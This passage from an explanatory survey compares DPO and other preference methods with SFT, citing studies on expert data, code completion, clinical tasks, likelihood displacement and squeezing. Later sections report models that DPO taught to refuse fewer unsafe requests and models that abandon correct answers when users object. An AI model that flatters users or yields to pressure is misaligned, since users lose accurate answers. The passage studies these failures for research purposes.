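Preference training has added little in several experiments where the gold responses were good and SFT had already taught the model most of what it lacked. In other experiments, DPO did much worse than SFT when used in its place. Preference comparisons may still be useful, because some of the experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit and others may have used unsuitable settings for DPO.

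### Answers written by experts

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) tested how to make a model answer in keeping with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, where many questions have no single correct answer. A good answer had to distinguish scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement and, where necessary, question a prompt's assumptions.

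Seven experts worked on the data for about a year. They compared responses from three models and kept a prompt if at least one response was unacceptable. For each prompt they kept, they wrote a better answer, edited an existing one or adopted a model's answer unchanged. This gave 2,782 SFT examples, and pairing acceptable answers with unacceptable ones gave 5,386 preference pairs.

The researchers mixed these data into a full training programme for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, with SFT first and DPO second. One version used no expert data, one used the expert SFT examples, and one used both those examples and the expert preference pairs. All three versions went through DPO on general data, so the experiment separates the effect of the expert pairs from the effect of DPO itself.

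Three senior experts then compared responses to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Comparison | First better | Second better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert data against expert SFT | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| No expert data against expert SFT and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Expert SFT against expert SFT and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

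The expert examples made up about 0.1% of the SFT data but had a large effect. Length may account for part of this effect, because the average response grew from 152 to 340 words and longer responses tended to win. Some of the extra length was intended, though, because the experts wanted fuller explanations. The judges had also led the teams that wrote the training data, which may have made them favour responses in that style.

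The expert pairs contained less new information. In 91% of them, the chosen response was an expert's answer that the model had already been trained on during SFT, so only the rejected response was new. SFT may already have corrected many of the faults in those rejected responses.

### What 150 prompts could detect

The model trained with the expert pairs led 28.0% to 20.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Sencar and colleagues took the majority verdict on each prompt, because three opinions about the same responses are not independent, and left out ties, joint failures and prompts without a majority. The p-value corresponds to a split of about 30 to 22 among the 52 decisive prompts. The better model would have needed to win 33 for a significant result.

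If the expert pairs improved the model enough for it to win 60% of decisive prompts in the long run, a test with 52 decisive prompts would detect the improvement only about 36% of the time. If the true figure were 70%, the test would detect it about 88% of the time. Detecting a 60% win rate four times out of five would take about 150 decisive prompts, or roughly 450 prompts in total if ties and split verdicts remained as common. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not rule out a modest one.

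The judges' agreement on this comparison was also close to chance, at 0.036, against 0.183 when they compared the SFT version with the version that had no expert data. One judge chose the two expert-trained models almost equally often, while another favoured the one with the expert pairs by 37.3% to 24.0%. Either the judges valued different things or the responses were too similar for them to prefer one consistently.

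### Learning where to stop

SFT has a clearer advantage in code completion, where a model must fill a gap in a file with code that fits and then stop. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tried to stop small models from inventing methods, variables and packages. For each of about 100,000 gaps, the chosen response was the developer's real code and the rejected response was a plausible error written by a GPT-5-series model.

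SFT used only the real code. DPO and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, used both responses. DPO appears to have replaced SFT, starting from the original Qwen2.5-Coder models. The table shows how often completions exactly matched the developer's code on Delulu, a test for invented names. The "cut" columns give scores after the researchers removed any lines beyond the correct number.

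| Training | 3B | 3B, cut | 7B | 7B, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 52.0% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 16.9% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 59.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to its failure to teach the model when to stop. This is plausible because the DPO gradient depends on the contrast between the two responses in a pair. Both responses fill the same gap and end at the same place, so the contrast contains little information about stopping. SFT trains the model to stop where the gap ends because every example ends there, and ORPO does the same because it keeps the SFT loss.

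However, failure to stop can't be the whole explanation. The larger DPO model was 37.5 points behind SFT, and removing the extra lines raised its score by only 1.6 points. This correction misses extra text on the same line, but the remaining gap is very large. The learning rate may also have been too high for DPO. The paper lists a single rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, and no separate DPO settings. In experiments by Meng's team, SimPO damaged a Llama model's performance in mathematics at a fifth of that rate.

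For the smaller model, DPO did beat SFT on Python gaps that needed several lines, though both methods lowered its score, from 27.1% before training to 19.5% after DPO and 11.0% after SFT. The gold responses were mostly one line long, and Erfanian and colleagues think SFT taught the smaller model to write short completions even where longer ones were needed.

They also credit SFT's success to selecting difficult errors, but the main experiment did not select examples by difficulty and SFT did not train on the errors. A simpler explanation is that real code provided many good gold responses. With 5,000 examples, the larger model scored 18.7%, far below its score before training. With 50,000, it scored 61.7%, the same as with the full dataset. Each run made one pass through its data, so the smaller datasets also meant fewer training steps.

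### Few prompts and small models

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested DPO after SFT on a much smaller scale, training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. For DPO, Shakespeare's own continuation was the chosen response and the model's attempt was the rejected one. The score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original.

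| Sonnets for SFT | Preference pairs | After SFT | After SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 131 | 97, from the same sonnets | 41.75 | 41.94 |
| Half | 65, from the other half | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| Half | 325, from the same 65 prompts | 41.46 | 41.46 |

The gains are no larger than the SFT model's variation between random seeds (standard deviation 0.28). Adding more rejected responses to the same 65 prompts did not help, and in that run the model scored best before DPO. With so few sonnets, splitting them evenly between SFT and DPO scored almost the same as using them all for SFT (41.74 and 41.75).

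The measure is also a poor test of poetry, because a good continuation in different words would score badly. DPO could therefore have improved the verse without raising the score. But Feng and Yang found that the SFT model's lines drifted in meaning and only loosely followed rhyme and metre. A model that cannot yet sustain a sonnet may need more examples or more capacity before it can benefit from finer comparisons.

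The other task, in which GPT-2 had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, had a definite answer and far more data. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT, 89.46% with DPO instead of SFT, and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from one run, and the DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, so the method may not have been standard DPO. The amount of data mattered much more, as SFT accuracy rose from 78.7% to 88.7% when the training set grew from 2,830 examples to 283,000.

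*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared the same three options on OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model with no previous chat training. A combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness rose from 32% to 52% with SFT, 41% with DPO alone and 55% with both. DPO had only one pass through the data and updated a small set of added parameters, while SFT had two passes. The test used just 100 prompts, so the three-point advantage of adding DPO could easily be due to chance.

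These studies provide only weak evidence that small models benefit less from DPO. The sonnet experiment used both a small model and few prompts, and Pant gave DPO less training than SFT. Neither study tested a larger model on the same data.

### Clinical tasks

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on several medical tasks. They tuned each stage separately and used the same preferred answers for both. The table gives the scores before training, after SFT and after DPO.

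| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Diagnose or choose a treatment (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarise a hospital discharge note (1–5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Send a message to a doctor or an assistant (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

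SFT was enough for recognising infections. The task had an explicit rule that a patient needed both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. With 300 training examples, SFT brought both models close to a perfect score and left DPO almost nothing to improve. DPO helped both models with diagnosis, summaries and the choice between doctor and assistant, but it helped only Llama with urgency.

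Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while negative examples help a model recognise more complex patterns, but they didn't test this directly. DPO greatly improved the choice between doctor and assistant, even though the rejected label added no information about the messages, as with the yes-or-no labels used by Sravanthi's team. Savage's team didn't train a comparison model with a second round of SFT, so the gain could have come from the loss, the settings or the additional training.

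DPO does not always succeed where SFT fails. Neither method helped on a classification task based on numbers in *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), an earlier version of the study.

### A prover with answers that can be checked

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did include a second round of SFT. Its models translate a problem into logical constraints and send them to Z3, a program that determines whether the constraints can all be true together. The models can correct their constraints and try again before answering. Z3 cannot check whether the constraints represent the original problem.

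A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, produced about 14,300 attempts at training problems. SFT used the 10,785 attempts that reached the right answer with a meaningful logical program. DPO then trained the model to prefer these attempts over failed ones and over correct answers with weak logical support. The researchers ran each trained model four times on 7,254 problems. The table shows how often all four answers were correct.

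| Model | Before training | After SFT | After SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

DPO mainly made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve. The 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models both solved 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved another 25 and SFT alone solved another 8. But SFT had already produced most of the gain in consistency. The untrained model had solved 97.0% of problems at least once in four attempts, so SFT was useful even for problems the model could already solve, but not reliably.

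The second round of SFT used the same amount of computation as DPO. On five difficult benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model got all four answers right 40.9% of the time after the first round of SFT, 43.9% after DPO and 44.0% after more SFT. Average accuracy was slightly higher after DPO, at 60.3% against 59.1% after more SFT. At least on these benchmarks, further training on good examples improved consistency as much as training on comparisons did. However, Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on the chosen responses made their Olmo 3 model worse.

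Before fine-tuning, the largest model was already correct on all four attempts for 97.7% of problems, so it had little room to improve. SFT lowered this score slightly, and DPO then raised it above where it started.

### Choosing whether to add DPO

Whether SFT is enough depends mainly on what the model still gets wrong after it. If the model lacks facts, a format or a way of reasoning, training on gold responses can teach these directly. If it can already give good answers but often chooses a worse one, preference pairs can target that error. The clinical message task fits the second case better, because SFT hardly improved the choice between doctor and assistant.

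Rejected responses collected before SFT may no longer represent the model's mistakes. DPO still gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, even if SFT has already made the rejected response very improbable, so some of the training goes into distinctions the model has already learned. Collecting new responses from the SFT model would show which faults remain.

The number of different prompts also matters, because many pairs can share one prompt. In the sonnet experiment, 325 pairs covered only 65 openings. Several bad replies to the same poem can teach a model what to avoid with that poem, but little about how to treat another.

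### What each method costs

Each step of DPO is slower than a step of SFT because it involves a second response and a reference model. On one GPU, Savage and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for 1,000 steps of SFT on the infection task and 50 minutes for 1,000 steps of DPO. For summaries, the times were 50 and 160 minutes. They ran DPO after SFT, so 1,000 steps of each would take 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as SFT alone. These times are still short for models of this size.

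The data can cost much more. Sencar and colleagues paid experts for a year's work, but they didn't need a separate round of labelling to make the pairs because the experts had already marked the unacceptable responses. DPO may be a cheap addition for a developer who already has gold responses and a record of rejected ones.

In the code experiment, the gold responses already existed, so the extra expense was in obtaining the rejected ones. Erfanian and colleagues made about 2.5 million requests to GPT-5-series models to build the pool from which they selected their pairs. SFT scored nearly the same as ORPO without training on any of the rejected responses.

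Comparisons may still be cheaper to collect than written answers when good answers are easier to recognise than to write. Evaluation adds to the cost. To detect a modest benefit from the expert pairs, Sencar and colleagues would have needed about 450 prompts and, with three judges, 1,350 expert judgements for that one comparison.

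## What goes wrong when the two responses are nearly alike?

The worked DPO example showed that the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, and the lost probability may go to something worse. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They found it most severe when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar, which is likely in pairs that teach a subtle distinction.

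Suppose a developer wants gentler criticism of the grandmother poem and writes two versions of the glasses reply that differ in one word. The chosen version calls the roses and tears "familiar", and the rejected version calls them "trite". The text before that word is identical, so its effects on the DPO gradient cancel. If each word is one token, the model then chooses between two tokens in the same context.

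### Deriving displacement for one token

Before choosing a token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, W_z. The token's score is the dot product W_z · h, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

The gradient of log π(z) with respect to h is W_z − W̄, where W̄ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. DPO subtracts the rejected token's gradient from the chosen token's. W̄ cancels, so training moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻. The token vectors change at the same time. Together, these updates change the log-probability of the chosen token in proportion to

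(W⁺ − W̄) · (W⁺ − W⁻) + (1 − π⁺ + π⁻) × |h|²

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The first term comes from moving h and the second from changing the token vectors. The second term is never negative, but the first can be, and the chosen token loses probability when the first outweighs the second.

The table shows an example with invented two-number vectors, where the first number represents the strength of the criticism. W⁺ − W⁻ is (−1, 1), and the step moves h by half of that.

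| Token | Vector | Dot product with (−1, 1) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1 | 60% | 30% |
| trite (rejected) | (2, −1) | −3 | 10% | 2% |
| lovely (in neither response) | (−1, 1) | +2 | 30% | 68% |

"Familiar" is now 16 times as probable as "trite", up from 6 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "trite" is the harsher criticism, so moving from "trite" towards "familiar" also moves the model away from criticism. "Lovely" therefore gains most, and a pair meant to teach gentler criticism has taught the model to flatter. The table leaves out the second term, which is small if h is short compared with the token vectors.

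If h were fixed, only the second term would remain, and the chosen token could not lose probability. This is why displacement did not occur in the earlier model of three replies with separate scores.

### Experiments with one-word answers

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement. They briefly trained three models with SFT, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

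| Model | Chosen over rejected | Fall in chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

In the last row, the probability moved to other forms of the same word, such as "yes" without a capital. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to something much worse than the chosen response.

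The catastrophic shifts did not last. In OLMo's "No over Never" runs, "Yes" had gained an average of 40 percentage points after 5 steps. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. In Llama's "Sure over Yes" runs, "Sure" ended well above its starting probability. The experiment shows that training on a preference between two similar words can temporarily push a model towards the opposite meaning.

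### Training to refuse made models refuse less

In a second experiment, which had more lasting effects, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A judge model identified refusals, and a refusal was always chosen over a non-refusal. If the responses were both refusals or both non-refusals, PairRM, the ranking model that Meng's team also used, picked the better one.

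DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on requests held out for testing. The models had already refused most of the requests before training, so the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals for more than 70% of the requests. Training lowered the probability of the chosen refusals, and some of that probability went to harmful answers.

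Training only on pairs of two refusals caused the fall, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. The size of the fall may be partly due to the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest that kept training stable. Meng's team used much lower rates for SimPO. The models were already chat models before this training, so the result applies to DPO after earlier fine-tuning, not to DPO in place of SFT.

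### Finding and filtering risky pairs

For responses of any length, write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to g⁺ · (g⁺ − g⁻), so the chosen response loses probability if

g⁺ · g⁻ > |g⁺|²

The chosen response loses probability only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. If g⁺ has length 1 and g⁻ has length 1.5, the chosen response loses probability when the angle between them is 30°, because 1.5 × cos 30° ≈ 1.3, which is greater than 1. At 60° the product is 0.75, so the chosen response gains probability.

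Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the two responses. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

A higher score indicates a greater risk of displacement. The exact formula multiplies each product of embeddings by its own coefficient, but the score sets every coefficient to 1. This is a rough approximation, since on average just over 69% of the true coefficients were positive.

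The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ran DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each drawn from a different part of the score range. For every model tested, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, so shared wording alone is a poor warning sign. In many high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was longer than the chosen one.

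In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. With about 370 training requests, 5% is roughly 18 pairs and 15% roughly 55.

Filtering suited this task because a pair of refusals contains no information about whether to refuse. When the distinction is subtle, filtering could remove the pairs that teach it. If the average embeddings of two responses have equal length, the adjusted score reaches its maximum of zero when they are identical, so the "familiar" and "trite" replies would probably be among the first removed. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs may still contain useful information even if they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss, and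 proposes using them as comparison signals instead.

### Why the model's favourite response gains

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement differently. They first consider training that only pushes a rejected response down. In the softmax model with one score per response, this is an SFT step in reverse, so it raises every other response's score in proportion to that response's probability. The most probable of these responses therefore gains most, which they call the squeezing effect.

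The table shows one such step for four possible replies to the poem, first when the rejected reply is improbable and then when it is the model's most probable reply.

| Reply | Start | After rejecting reply D | After rejecting reply A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.6% | 59.6% |
| B | 20% | 14.0% | 28.1% |
| C | 8% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| D | 2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Rejecting the improbable reply D also makes B and C less probable, although neither was rejected, and A, the most probable reply, gains the probability that the others lose. If A is flattering, training against the rare fault in D has made flattery more common. Rejecting A makes all the other replies more probable.

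Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using SFT followed by DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and several unrelated texts. All of these became less probable during DPO, but the total log-probability of the most probable token at each position in the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens do not necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

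Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain displacement in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland derived it. DPO also pushes the chosen response up, and with one-token responses and a fixed h, this upward push always outweighs the downward one. The objection is correct for that setting but does not rule out squeezing in longer responses. Once two responses diverge, the upward and downward pushes act after different text and no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in that case. Both accounts can be true: similar embeddings may lower the chosen response's probability, while squeezing helps determine where that probability goes.

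Later work has extended the second account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that accept images, traces squeezing to rejected responses that the model can already easily distinguish from the preferred ones, because the DPO weight often does not shrink enough to remove their influence. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that reinforcement learning and methods for making models forget information also lower the probability of some responses, so they can have the same problem.

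### Changing the responses or the SFT stage

If improbable rejected responses cause squeezing, one remedy is to sample both responses from the model being trained, since its own responses are more probable. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason why DPO often works better with such pairs. But displacement was severe in the refusal experiment, even though its pairs also came from the model being trained. Sampling both responses from the same model can also produce two responses of the same kind.

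Another remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Ren and Sutherland compared this with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The model trained on both won 47% of comparisons before DPO, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. It was also trained on twice as many SFT responses, which may account for some of the gain. For the poem, this would mean teaching the model to flatter and then training it to stop, which is risky if the DPO stage is too weak.

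### Changing the loss

DPO-Positive, a loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability below its value under the reference model. It subtracts this amount from the DPO margin:

βλ × max(0, log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the worked DPO example, with λ = 5, the loss for the state where the glasses reply fell by 1 rises from 0.554 to 0.798, while the state where it gained keeps its loss of 0.554.

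Displacement can still happen with the penalty. If the flattering reply fell by 9 instead of 4, the loss would be 0.554 again, even though the glasses reply would still have fallen by 1. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly objects that rejected responses still dominate training and can make responses unlike the training data more probable.

A more direct safeguard is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, this stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering raised them further. Yuan and colleagues tested the same addition on general chat with Llama 3 8B, applying each loss after SFT. The table shows the best of the five strengths they tried for the SFT term, alongside the basic version of their own method.

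| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Chosen response more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, and the last column is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The SFT term helped little, though it may have kept the chosen responses from losing probability, which none of these columns measures. The best strength for the term was low (0.03), and an SFT term can lower chat scores, as it did when Meng's team added one to SimPO.

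Yuan and colleagues' method addresses a different problem, premature satisfaction, and both responses can still lose probability when it is used. It would probably make little difference for the "familiar" and "trite" replies, because a reference model is likely to give such similar texts similar probabilities.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) targets the response that gains probability from squeezing. Its loss adds a penalty on the response that the reference model produces by always picking the most probable token. This penalty makes sense if that response is flattering, but could do harm if it is one of the honest replies.

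Removing the downward push altogether might also reduce DPO's advantage over SFT on unfamiliar prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated DPO's upward and downward pushes and found that, later in training, the downward push shaped the model's behaviour on such prompts.

### Is SimPO spared?

SimPO can displace probability too. It divides each gradient by the length of its response, so the chosen response loses probability if

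g⁺ · g⁻ > (|y⁻| / |y⁺|) × |g⁺|²

where |y| is the number of tokens. If the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one, the threshold is twice as high as in DPO, which offers some protection against the long rejected responses common among high-scoring pairs. If the chosen response is the longer one, SimPO is more vulnerable than DPO. With 40 tokens in the glasses reply and 20 in the flattering one, the threshold is half as high. For two versions of a reply that differ in one word, the lengths are almost equal and the two methods have the same threshold.

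Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to losses that weight the responses differently, including SimPO, but their experiments covered only DPO and IPO. The best direct evidence on SimPO comes from Meng's team, who found that the chosen responses' average log-probability fell as the target margin increased.

### Why near-identical pairs can still work

Displacement does no harm if the probability goes to other good responses. Razin and colleagues think this usually happens in general chat, where DPO has often succeeded. In mathematics few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. Feedback on a poem falls somewhere between the two, with many honest replies but also many flattering ones.

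The way the two responses differ also matters. ARCANE's same-character pairs differed mostly in what Song's team wanted to teach, and going further in that direction could still give a suitable response. When both responses were refusals, the contrast reflected whatever else PairRM ranked higher. The "familiar" and "trite" pair has a relevant contrast but doesn't limit how far the model moves. Adding a pair in which "familiar" is preferred to "lovely" would set a limit, because moving towards "lovely" would raise the loss on that pair.

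Pairs can also interfere with one another. Razin and colleagues prove, for one-token responses, that displacement tends to get worse when the chosen response to one prompt is the rejected response to another. Distinctions that depend on context often need such reversals. For example, a hint is the better response for a pupil but the worse one for an engineer. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changed the probability of related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as a possible cause of displacement.

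Developers cannot detect any of this from a growing margin. They can detect displacement by comparing the chosen responses' log-probabilities before and after training, but they have to sample from the trained model to find out whether it now replaces "familiar" with another tactful word or with "lovely".

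## What else changes in the model?

Preference training can change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a question correctly and then abandons the answer because the user objects. The version of Olmo 3 7B that answers without writing out its reasoning did this 12.5% of the time after SFT and 31.6% after DPO, although the preference data contained no visible examples of this behaviour. The rate was still 33.0% after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

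The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so most were fairly easy. In separate conversations, the user followed each correct answer with one of 11 objections that didn't suggest another answer, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an order to correct the mistake immediately. DPO made the model more likely to give way to these vague objections. When six other objections named a particular wrong option, both models almost always gave way, the SFT model 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%.

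### Different pairs of teachers

In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. DPO on the first group alone brought the rate to 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the second.

To test whether the teacher models were responsible, Blank and colleagues kept the prompts from the first group and had nine models from three families write new responses. They then trained 15 more models with DPO, all starting from the same SFT model. Each learned from a different combination of chosen and rejected teacher, always within one family. The researchers predicted each trained model's rate from

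log (chosen teacher's rate / rejected teacher's rate)

This measure is zero when the two teachers give way to users equally often. It uses a logarithm because DPO's implicit reward is also the logarithm of a ratio. If one teacher writes every chosen response and the other writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two teachers assign to a response. The ratio of their sycophancy rates is a rough substitute for that reward, because the training pairs almost never show a user objecting.

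The prediction worked fairly well, accounting for 76% of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76). The table shows some of the combinations.

| Chosen teacher (own rate) | Rejected teacher (own rate) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
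| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

In the first row, the trained model gave way almost three times as often as the more sycophantic of its two teachers. Llama 3.1 8B gives way far more often than Qwen3 32B, but the model trained to prefer Llama 3.1 8B's responses was less sycophantic than the one trained to prefer Qwen3 32B's, because the rejected Llama teacher gave way almost as often as the chosen one. In the bold-headings experiment by Geng's team, the difference in the number of headings between the chosen and rejected responses also mattered more than the number in the chosen ones.

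Reversing the labels of the original pair, as in the last row, cut the rate to 0.6%, but this is not a remedy. The reversed model scored 39.3% on the full MMLU test, compared with 56.3% for the SFT model, partly because a fifth of its answers reached the length limit before naming an option. It also gave in 81.7% of the time when the user proposed a specific wrong answer.

The teachers' own sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its responses doubled the SFT model's sycophancy rate, while preferring the smaller model's responses halved it. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic in this study, so some of the correlation may come from another difference between large and small models. For example, larger models may follow instructions more closely, and "Correct yourself" is an instruction as well as an objection.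 The two OLMo 2 models provide some evidence against this, because the smaller one is more sycophantic and preferring its responses raised the rate, though only by about 5 points.

DPO does not raise the rate with every dataset. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used judged responses from many models, lowered it from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but used responses from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised it to 27.0%.

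### SFT, SimPO and other losses

The researchers also trained the Olmo 3 SFT model on the full preference dataset with other methods, including two forms of anchored preference optimisation (APO). APO is related to DPO but also controls whether the chosen response becomes more or less probable.

| Training after the original SFT | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
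| DPO | 31.6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% |
| KTO | 33.6% |
| SimPO | 39.2% |
| IPO | 42.4% |
| ORPO | 44.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% |

SFT on the same chosen responses added 8.8 points, less than half of DPO's 19.1. All six other preference methods matched or exceeded DPO's increase, so dropping the reference model, as SimPO does, doesn't protect against it. The order among the six is less certain because each method had its own settings, and more than a quarter of the IPO model's second answers and almost half of the APO-Down model's were unreadable.

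### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues first looked for a few bad examples that might have caused the rise and could be removed to fix it. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 of these. In all 11, both the chosen and rejected responses complied with a reasonable request. Claude Sonnet 5 then rated how strongly each response endorsed the user's position, from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.501 for chosen responses and 0.511 for rejected ones. When just one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the data, taken at face value, should have taught the model to correct its users.

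The researchers next used the model's internal activity to choose which preference pairs to remove. They measured how this activity differed between the SFT and DPO models on the test questions, and how it differed between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. They then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to the difference between the models. Removing 60,000 pairs this way did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour.

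Another method scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made models at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's own training settings, there was no difference.

Random samples of the two-teacher pairs show why filtering has so little effect. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as with the full dataset of roughly 260,000. The tendency seems to be spread thinly over a very large number of pairs that each look harmless. A filter that removes 60,000 of them leaves more than enough to produce the full effect.

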